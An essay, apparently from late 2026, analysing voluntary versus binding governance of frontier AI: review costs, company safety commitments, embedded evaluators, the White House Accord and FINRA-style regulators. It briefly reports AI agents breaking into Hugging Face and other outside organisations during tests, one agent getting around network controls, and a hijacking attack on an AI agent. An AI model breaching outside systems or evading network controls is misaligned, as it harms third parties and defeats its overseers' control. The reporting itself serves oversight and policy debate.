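California's governor vetoed one frontier AI bill in September 2024 and signed a lighter one in September 2025. In the year between, five new models successively took first place on the research group Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks.

Critics also expect a regulator to become slow. In July Krishnan told the podcast *Law, disrupted* that before the Trump administration the United States had gone more than 30 years without approving a nuclear reactor. In fact, regulators approved two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012, but approvals were rare. Regulators were only part of the reason, since for much of that time electricity companies hardly applied.

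A law can stay current by leaving out technical details. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules for frontier AI, including six American state bills, the EU's code of practice and the voluntary commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024. Under all nine, developers are expected to write and publish a safety framework, and to assess and reduce each model's risks. None of these duties depends on a particular test, so a new model does not make them obsolete.

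Treaties can allow for revision too. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, lets a two-thirds majority tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, if most rich countries and most poor countries agree. The change then binds every member without new ratification.

Voluntary standards are not always faster than binding rules. An ISO standard may take three years from formal proposal to approval, and at the recent pace the leader of Epoch's index would change about 20 times in that period. The pace of AI development is a strong objection to a statute that fixes test questions or computing thresholds until the legislature votes again, but not to binding duties whose details experts can revise.

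### Small developers and open models

A review costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. A $5 million evaluation would be 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $5 billion in sales, but half the revenue of one with $10 million. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) predicted that mandatory vetting would do little for security and would significantly harm competition. Hinton's comparison with drugs strengthens this concern, because very few companies could afford $1 billion of testing.

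Supporters of binding rules usually reply that the law can exempt small companies, as California exempts them from its heavier duties. Krishnan says the federal review matters only to "a very, very small subset of companies". Ball (2025), in an essay he co-wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, suggested regulating large developers themselves instead of individual models.

Such an exemption is safe only as long as dangerous models are expensive to build. Carpenter and Ezell point out that better algorithms are lowering the cost, and that small organisations can alter a model considerably after its original training. These organisations would also find it hardest to test their models rigorously. But if one of them could build a model that helped design a pathogen, the law would have to cover that organisation despite the burden of testing.

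Open-weight developers have a different problem, because they cannot recall their models. The bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, which CSIS calls one of the bill's most controversial provisions. Krishnan claims that the bill would have made open models illegal in practice, because company heads would have faced criminal liability. He exaggerates, because before the bill passed, legislators removed a threat of perjury charges and limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control.

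The same difficulty is a reason to check open models before release. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so testers will usually have seen a closed model with similar abilities. If the closed model posed no serious danger even without its safeguards, they could clear the open one quickly.

Exemptions and quick clearance would remove most of the burden from developers of harmless models, but they would not help the developer of an open model that turned out to be dangerous, because the review would be meant to stop its release.

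### Political control of releases

A government that can block a model can demand something in return for approval. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, points to China, where companies at first had to register their algorithms only after deploying them. Regulators later withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and ideology, which turned the register into a licensing system. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that critics of the White House fear it would use licensing for censorship. An American licensing law could also be challenged in court under the First Amendment's protection of free speech, according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025).

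Yet the United States already had a voluntary system when the government forced Fable 5 offline in June. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes FDA-style approval, concluded in July that the informal arrangement was "somehow worse than a formal licensing process".

Ball came to a similar view in *Leviathan Waking*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He does not want an "FDA for AI", but he notes that the FDA can refuse a drug only for reasons listed in law. It must explain the refusal in writing, and the company can appeal within the agency and then in court. Ball wants Congress to pass a law that restrains the government as well as the companies.

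Under Ball's plan, elected politicians would decide how much risk to accept, while private bodies under public supervision would settle technical questions, such as how serious a jailbreak is. He takes this idea from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who wants several such bodies to compete. With competition, developers might choose the most lenient body, as banks before 2008 could shop around for a good credit rating.

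A statute does not keep politics out entirely. In December 2011 the US health secretary overruled the FDA when it was ready to let girls under 17 buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. In April 2013 a federal judge called her decision politically motivated and ordered the agency to lift the restriction. The court corrected the abuse, but it took 16 months. At the recent pace, about ten models in turn would have led Epoch's index in that time, so an AI law would need a much faster appeal.

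Fear of political abuse is thus a better argument for a narrow law than for the present arrangement. It would support a voluntary system only if the government also gave up improvised powers like June's export controls. In an international body, one country's delegates could delay another country's companies, which is a reason to leave blocking decisions to national authorities.

### What a 30-day delay costs

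In May Trump called off the first signing of his AI order about three hours before the ceremony. According to Lawfare, he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way" of America's lead over China and everyone else. Delay can also hurt the public. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites estimates that the FDA's delays over heart drugs called beta-blockers led to thousands of deaths each year. If a new model is good at finding software flaws, holding it back for a month could leave those flaws unfixed for another month.

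Epoch AI found that 17 models took first place on its index between February 2024 and June 2026, and that each held it for a median of about seven weeks. A 30-day review takes up about 61% of that time (30 ÷ 49). Whether a company loses that much depends on what its rivals do. Suppose company A finishes a model on day 0, and company B finishes a better one on day 49:

| Who waits | A releases | B releases | A's time in the lead |
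|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Day 0 | Day 49 | 49 days |
| Both, for 30 days | Day 30 | Day 79 | 49 days |
| Only A, for 30 days | Day 30 | Day 49 | 19 days |
| A for 60 days, B for 10 | Day 60 | Day 59 | None |

If both companies wait 30 days for the review, A keeps its full lead. A loses most of it only if B skips the review, which a voluntary system allows. A compulsory review would protect a careful company better, provided that the testers spent about the same time on each model. If they spent 60 days on A's model and 10 on B's, B would release first.

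A one-month wait hurts some people even when it applies equally to everyone. Customers get every improvement a month later. A new company with nothing else to sell loses a month's income, while its established rivals keep selling their older models. If the new company spends $20 million a month, it must raise another $20 million before its first sale.

Chinese developers would not have to wait for an American review. Epoch AI estimates that their models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. A 30-day delay would shorten the average gap by about a seventh, or the smallest by a quarter. The 90-day review in the draft the White House scrapped would have shortened the smallest gap by three-quarters.

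The loss does not have to grow over time. If American developers keep training the next model during each review, every release comes 30 days later than it would have, and the gap shrinks by 30 days only once. If they had to stop work during each review, every generation would add another 30 days of delay, and the gap would shrink by four months over four generations.

These figures are rough and understate some leads, because Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is too small to be reliable. It also finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a 30-day lead amounts to little more than one point, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score, and few customers would switch suppliers for so small a difference.

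Trump's worry is justified for long reviews and for any review that interrupts training, but it is a weak objection to a 30-day check that every leading American developer must undergo.

### Why states may prefer soft commitments

Countries may sign a voluntary agreement when they would refuse a binding one. Abbott and Snidal (2000) explain why in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*. They judge how "hard" an agreement is by whether it legally binds its members, how precisely it describes their duties, and whether it gives an outside body, such as a court, the power to interpret and apply it. An agreement can be hard in one respect and soft in another. For example, a treaty could oblige states to test frontier models "appropriately" without specifying the tests, and a detailed testing manual could be voluntary.

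States dislike giving up control over national security, and they hesitate to bind themselves when they cannot predict what a commitment will require of them. Both concerns apply to AI. A non-binding agreement lets governments try an arrangement and revise it as they learn. The United States, which rejects global governance of AI, has nevertheless joined the international network of testing institutes and agreed to exchange warnings with China.

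People may also share more when they do not fear punishment. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. AI companies might report near misses more readily under a similar promise. But pilots value this protection because the FAA can suspend their licences. A developer that faces no penalty gains nothing from immunity, so the example supports voluntary reporting within a binding system.

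Wide membership may still come with shallow commitments. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than what the states would have done anyway. Abbott and Snidal think hard law is worth its drawbacks when states have much to gain from cooperation but are strongly tempted to cheat. Two governments that each hope to win a race in AI are in that position.

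Founders could therefore combine binding and voluntary rules. Members might accept a binding duty to report the theft of a model's weights, for example, while treating shared test methods as recommendations. Voluntary commitments make it easier to start cooperating, but they are a poor guarantee that a state will hold back a model it badly wants to release.

### Pressure without a statute

A company may have to follow a voluntary standard even if no law requires it. Adam Thierer, a prominent critic of AI licensing, has argued that tools such as self-regulation and lawsuits can deal with AI's harms. Carpenter and Ezell reply that in medicine and many other fields these tools operate alongside government approval, so using them doesn't rule out requiring approval too.

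**Procurement.** Governments can refuse to buy from companies that do not comply. Liu describes how this worked for a cybersecurity framework that NIST, the US standards agency, published in 2014 as voluntary guidance. In 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it, and agencies that implemented it poorly risked cuts to their technology budgets. The framework then spread to government contractors and from them to other companies.

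Procurement can enforce a voluntary standard only on companies that want the government's money. In 2012 the Obama administration published a voluntary set of consumer privacy rights, but as Liu points out, the government was not Facebook's customer and did not fund Google's technology. A draft law to make the rights enforceable got no sponsor in Congress. Procurement would also fail if the government needed a model so badly that it waived the standard.

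**Insurance.** Insurers can charge careless companies more, or refuse to cover them. Carpenter and Ezell note that insurers almost act as a second regulator in American medicine, because patients who want their insurer to pay need a recognised provider and a listed product. An insurer could similarly require an AI developer to pass an outside audit.

But insurers need records of past losses to set a price, and few exist for frontier AI. The largest losses may also be too big to insure. A 1-in-1,000 chance each year of $100 billion in damage justifies a premium of about $100 million, but an insurer would have to collect that premium for a thousand years to pay one claim. Insurers may prefer to exclude such losses from their policies, and a developer can go without cover if no law or customer requires it.

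**Liability.** Courts can use a voluntary standard to judge whether a company took reasonable care, as BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) explains. Suppose a model helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, and the model's developer had skipped a test that most competitors run. The hospital's lawyers would present the skipped test as evidence of negligence. Liu notes that several states, including Ohio and Utah, also give companies a defence against data-breach lawsuits if their security follows a recognised standard such as NIST's.

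An industry cannot always avoid liability by agreeing on a weak standard. In 1932 a US appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though few owners supplied radios at the time. The result could be different if a law made compliance with the weak standard a complete defence.

Lawsuits are a poor deterrent when victims cannot show which model caused the harm, or when the developer cannot pay. A company worth $1 billion can lose at most $1 billion in court, whether it causes a $1 billion disaster or a $100 billion one.

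Companies can also face legal action for false promises. BBB National Programs cites Federal Trade Commission actions against DoNotPay and Air AI over unsupported claims about their AI. A developer that falsely claimed to follow a safety standard could face similar action, but it could avoid the risk by promising less.

Customers can write a standard into their contracts. A shop that accepts payment cards, for example, has to follow security rules that Visa, Mastercard and other card companies wrote, and its bank may charge the shop if it doesn't. A hospital could likewise require in its contract that an AI developer hold a certificate, admit auditors and report incidents within a day.

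Contracts give outsiders little protection, because a buyer such as a hospital has no reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon. The hospital also can't insist on much if only two or three companies sell the kind of model it needs. Someone who downloads an open model usually has no supplier to bargain with.

Procurement rules and contracts also have little effect on a model that its developer is still testing. No customer's terms applied to the OpenAI evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and Hugging Face could sue only afterwards.

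## How far companies have kept voluntary commitments

An AI standards body would need fewer penalties if companies kept their voluntary safety promises. Companies first made such promises jointly to a government in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments at the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

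### The White House commitments

The companies promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws and label AI-generated content. They also promised to publish reports on their models, study harms to society and work on large problems such as climate change. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on these commitments, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. The scores are based only on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

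The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9%, but its company scores fit the lower figure.) A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence of compliance. Seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to describe how they guard their weights. Some signatories also build few models of their own, so they have little to guard.

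Other scores are probably too high. The average for labelling AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that make no images or sound got full marks. Meta earned a point on child protection for its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but these reports also advertise the models, so the companies might have published them without a commitment.

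Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had arrangements to share non-public safety information with the US government. The White House created no system for checking the commitments, so outside researchers had to gather the evidence afterwards.

### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This promise was easier to check than earlier ones. Each framework would set out which risks the company considered intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to posing them. Twenty companies eventually signed, including the leading American developers and three Chinese ones, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.

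Eight of the 20 companies, including all three from China, had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which appeared nine months after the deadline. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18%, but a company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%. Many commitments were so vague that an outsider could not tell whether the company had kept them.

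Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended vague early frameworks before most of them existed. He compared them to the first version of a product, which a company releases to find its faults. He wanted critics to look less at rigour and more at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve open questions. Karnofsky joined Anthropic soon afterwards. His test is reasonable, but a company can also revise a framework to make it weaker.

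OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic went further in February 2026 and removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

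The Seoul commitments contain no such exception. Signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Anthropic could reply that a careful company that stops alone may only let a careless one take the lead. But the new pledge will seldom require a pause, because leads are short. First place on Epoch AI's index changes about every seven weeks.

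Anthropic's revised policy also relies on regular risk reports, which the company has let outsiders criticise. In May, METR (2026), a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's claims about AI systems that automate AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with a small sample and imprecise questions.

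METR took a more favourable view of the risk in the next report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic's systems have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research, according to a post that the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A company that writes its own thresholds also decides when it has reached them, though in this case the disagreement is public.

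### Access, disclosure and pauses

Voluntary access for government testers began unevenly. In 2023, leading developers promised to let Britain's institute test their models. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so by June 2024, but that it was unclear whether OpenAI had given access before release. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute, now CAISI, access to their major new models before and after release (FedScoop, *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*).

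Some of this testing made products safer. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI says CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. CAISI combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, which could let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI, which had access to models without some of their guardrails, sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse.

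OpenAI chose these examples, and CAISI attacked the agent after its release, so customers already had the vulnerable version. Still, the institutes found faults, and the company fixed them without a legal order.

The incidents of 2026 tested companies' openness harder because they were embarrassing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Anadolu Agency reported that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. The public therefore learned of the earliest case at least three months after it happened.

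OpenAI let three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigate the July attack. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that they had two days on site at first and six in the end. The researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output often left out key details or was wrong.

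In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that figure, and outsiders cannot check it against a complete list because companies choose which incidents to publish.

Both companies also stopped some of their own work. For two weeks in August, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards), and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After an agent got around network controls on 20 September, OpenAI suspended more training. It also shelved the October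 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The companies made these pauses although no law required them to and delaying a model costs its developer money. But the pauses followed failures, and the companies alone decided what to stop and when to restart. OpenAI said it would resume the training it suspended in September once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. A binding rule would give someone else a say in that decision.

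### The pledge to embed evaluators

On 12 September Dario Amodei promised that independent evaluators would work inside Anthropic. Sam Altman then promised the same at OpenAI, with "employee-like access". By early December both companies had taken steps to keep the pledge, but neither had shown that it had fully kept it.

Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its partner within a week. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said embedded evaluators would watch models in training, speak directly to employees and verify that Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments. It admitted many details were unsettled. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

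On the day of that announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that "meaningfully independent" evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture does not seem to meet this condition, because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, as Tom's Guide notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for its work, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

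OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. Their tasks are narrower than Altman's promise suggested.

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
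| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Examine models' inner workings during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

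According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo won the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, so readers will know about some of the gaps.

The larger omission is that no assessor will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Anthropic had described this check as one of the main purposes of embedded evaluators.

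Employees may also hesitate to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this.

For its recent review of Anthropic, METR had access closer to what both companies promised. It interviewed researchers and saw test scores for unreleased models, and concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the review began before the pledge and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

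METR could state its main conclusions freely, but it disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish said that publishing the evidence could help other developers go faster. That may be true, but without the evidence, readers have to trust METR. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. METR takes no payment from AI companies, although some have given it free access to their models.

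Companies can avoid that much secrecy on some questions. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk that AI agents inside their companies would operate without permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except in a few cases that it marks in the text.

### The White House Accord

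The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is one page long. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each agreed to four layers of control:

- monitoring its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and preventing them from breaking into other systems
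- giving an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- having an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them
- making an independent committee of the board responsible for seeing that the company fixes any problems

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. But the Accord doesn't name a common auditor or a test method, as Business Standard explains in *US AI accord*. A company can choose an auditor it does other business with, and the auditor reports to the company's board. None of the four layers requires anyone to publish the results.

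The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord as saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Trump calls the current arrangement "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

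According to CNA, the follow-up meeting on 3 December gave each company until 31 December to form its internal team and announce a process for stopping models from getting into outside systems unexpectedly, in addition to hiring an auditor. OpenAI says its four embedded assessments support its commitments under the Accord, so this narrower arrangement may satisfy the Accord without fulfilling Altman's earlier promise.

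### Chemicals and nuclear power

Two older American industries regulated themselves after disasters, with very different results. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's main association then adopted Responsible Care, a programme under which members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions: The Chemical Industry's Responsible Care Program* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the programme with non-members, using a government register of toxic emissions from about 3,600 factories between 1987 and 1996. It adjusted for each factory's size and type of business. Companies that polluted more were more likely to belong. Once the programme began, members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members did. The industry association could expel a company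 that ignored the programme's codes, but it had never done so, and during those years the programme did not require outside inspections of factories.

Responsible Care may have worked better against accidents than against emissions. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that it reduced members' accidents by about two-thirds. An explosion harms a company immediately and makes the news, while few people notice slow progress on emissions. AI companies may also work harder to prevent another public break-in than to reduce a risk that outsiders can't see.

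The nuclear operators set up a stricter scheme. In 1979, months after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs an American nuclear power plant belongs to it. INPO sends inspectors, some on loan from other plants, to grade each site about every two years. The chief executives see one another's grades at a private meeting, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium.

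These grades mattered because a regulator backed them. *Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's management was to blame, and its two top executives soon left.

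Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the 2000s. The commission tightened its own rules over the same period, so not all of the decline can be attributed to INPO. Both INPO and the commission also missed some dangers. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel.

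| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | American frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a poor performer | Expulsion, which the association never used | Pressure from other chief executives; higher premiums | None in the Accord |
| Outside inspection | Not required | Regular visits to every plant | Evaluators that the company chooses |
| Shared reputation | Moderate | Strong, because one accident can threaten the whole industry | Moderate, because customers can move to a rival |
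| Regulator behind the scheme | Enforced pollution laws, but not the codes | Could shut a plant | Could not require a licence before release, though it had export powers |

AI companies share some of the nuclear operators' fear of one another's mistakes. The Hugging Face attack led to demands for rules on the whole industry, and Anthropic and OpenAI made their pledges on evaluators within two months of each other's first disclosures. But most nuclear operators sold electricity in their own regions, so they lost little by telling one another about faults. AI developers compete for the same customers, and Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report because it might help competitors.

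The missing regulator is easier to supply. The European Commission can already restrict or withdraw a model, which gives companies a reason to take an outside evaluator's warning seriously. A US law could give them the same reason without prescribing the evaluator's tests. INPO's history suggests that voluntary inspection works best when companies know they may face consequences for ignoring it.

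### Signs of a working scheme

Outsiders should look first at how companies act when a commitment becomes inconvenient. Anthropic plans to publish a report on where it stands relative to its policy, after METR raised doubts about the early-warning threshold. If the company accepts that its models have crossed a threshold, it should take the steps its policy requires. If it rewrites the threshold instead, it should explain what new evidence justified the change, and an outside reviewer should be free to disagree.

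Vague wording also makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept a promise. A promise to make internal controls "robust", for example, is harder to check than a promise to hire an auditor by 31 December, because there is no exact point at which controls become robust. Wang and colleagues suggest that each commitment should state its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

A company's contract with an outside evaluator is more informative than its announcement of the evaluation. The contract should let the evaluator choose whom to interview, disclose what the company withheld and check whether the company follows its own rules. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), by May 2025 only Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, stood out for promising outside reviews of whether they follow their own rules.

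A working scheme will sometimes reveal problems at its member companies. If every signatory of the Accord passes every audit for several years, the auditors are probably not looking hard enough. A company that fails an audit should face a consequence, such as a delayed release or a lost government contract.

The best evidence would come from comparing companies inside and outside the scheme, as King and Lenox did. They could do this because the law required factories to report their emissions, whether or not the owners had joined Responsible Care. No such register exists for AI incidents. An international body could start one by asking governments to collect reports from every frontier developer, including those that have made no commitments.

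## Voluntary standards that become binding

A register of AI incidents that covers every frontier developer needs some legal force, because companies that have made no commitments have little reason to report their failures. But a government can supply that force without writing the technical rules itself. From 1968, American electricity companies relied on voluntary standards for grid stability from an industry body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC).

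The reliability standards that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes for the US power grid were once voluntary. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees, and the failure spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Investigators found that companies had broken several of the standards. In 2005, Congress let the federal energy regulator make them binding, and 83 became mandatory in June 2007. NERC still writes the standards, but the regulator can reject one or order NERC to cover a new subject. Companies that break the standards can be fined more than $1 million a day.

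Several proposals for AI would similarly start with voluntary standards that later become binding. They differ mainly in who checks the developers and what happens to a company that refuses to take part.

### How FINRA gets its power

The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). FINRA writes rules, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses people who sell securities and resolves disputes.

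FINRA's power starts with compulsory membership. Federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one, so a broker that dislikes its rules cannot leave and keep trading.

To make a new rule, FINRA files a draft with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that supervises it. The SEC publishes the draft for comment and has at most 240 days to approve or reject it. The SEC can also change FINRA's existing rules on its own initiative.

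FINRA's examiners then inspect member firms. If they find a serious breach, FINRA brings a case before a panel, which usually has one FINRA hearing officer and two members from the industry. The panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court. On FINRA's board, governors from outside the industry must outnumber industry governors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

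Because FINRA membership is compulsory, expulsion can put a broker out of business. The Cato Institute (2026) warns that an AI body could have similar power if companies needed its certificate to release a model. But in November 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought Alpine would probably win its argument that a private body cannot have the final say. An American AI body that blocked a release would therefore need a government agency that could review the decision quickly.

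FINRA can also miss dangers at the edge of its remit. Between 2003 and 2005, its predecessor received warnings from at least five sources about Allen Stanford, whose brokerage sold certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua. FINRA's own review found that staff had hesitated partly because they were unsure whether the certificates counted as securities. Stanford's fraud grew to about $7 billion before it collapsed in 2009. An AI body that reviewed models only before their release could similarly miss harm done during internal tests, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

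### Google's plan

According to Lawfare, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI rules in June 2026, and Google modeled its proposed regulator on FINRA. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Companies would pay for it, and a federal department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy would oversee it. Independent directors and industry representatives would sit on its board, but the paper does not specify which would have the majority.

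Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. The FARO could start with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations used in training, then replace it with a test of whether a model could give substantial help with cyberattacks or expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

At first the FARO would have no technical standards to enforce. Each company would publish its own safety framework and hire an auditor once a year to check that the company had followed it. Before releasing a substantially new model, the company would attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework and tested the model properly. Once the FARO had adopted benchmarks and technical standards, it could require independent audits of the models themselves.

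A company with a weak framework could pass every audit in the early years. Still, the audits would show whether a company follows its own rules, which OpenAI's embedded assessors will not do. The audits would also give the FARO several years of evidence about which rules work.

A critic of the plan argues in Tech Policy Press that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. The FARO would deal with threats to national security and public safety, while existing law would cover most other harms. That narrow scope leaves out common worries such as jobs and privacy, but the body would have some chance of testing for the risks it does cover.

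Google's international proposal is harder to defend. It wants other governments to sign reciprocity agreements under which they would automatically accept the FARO's verification of a model. Those governments would have no vote in the FARO, and its mistakes would affect all of them, as happened when other countries relied on the American certification of the 737 MAX. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the EU, Britain, South Korea and Japan to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards.

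### Hassabis's plan

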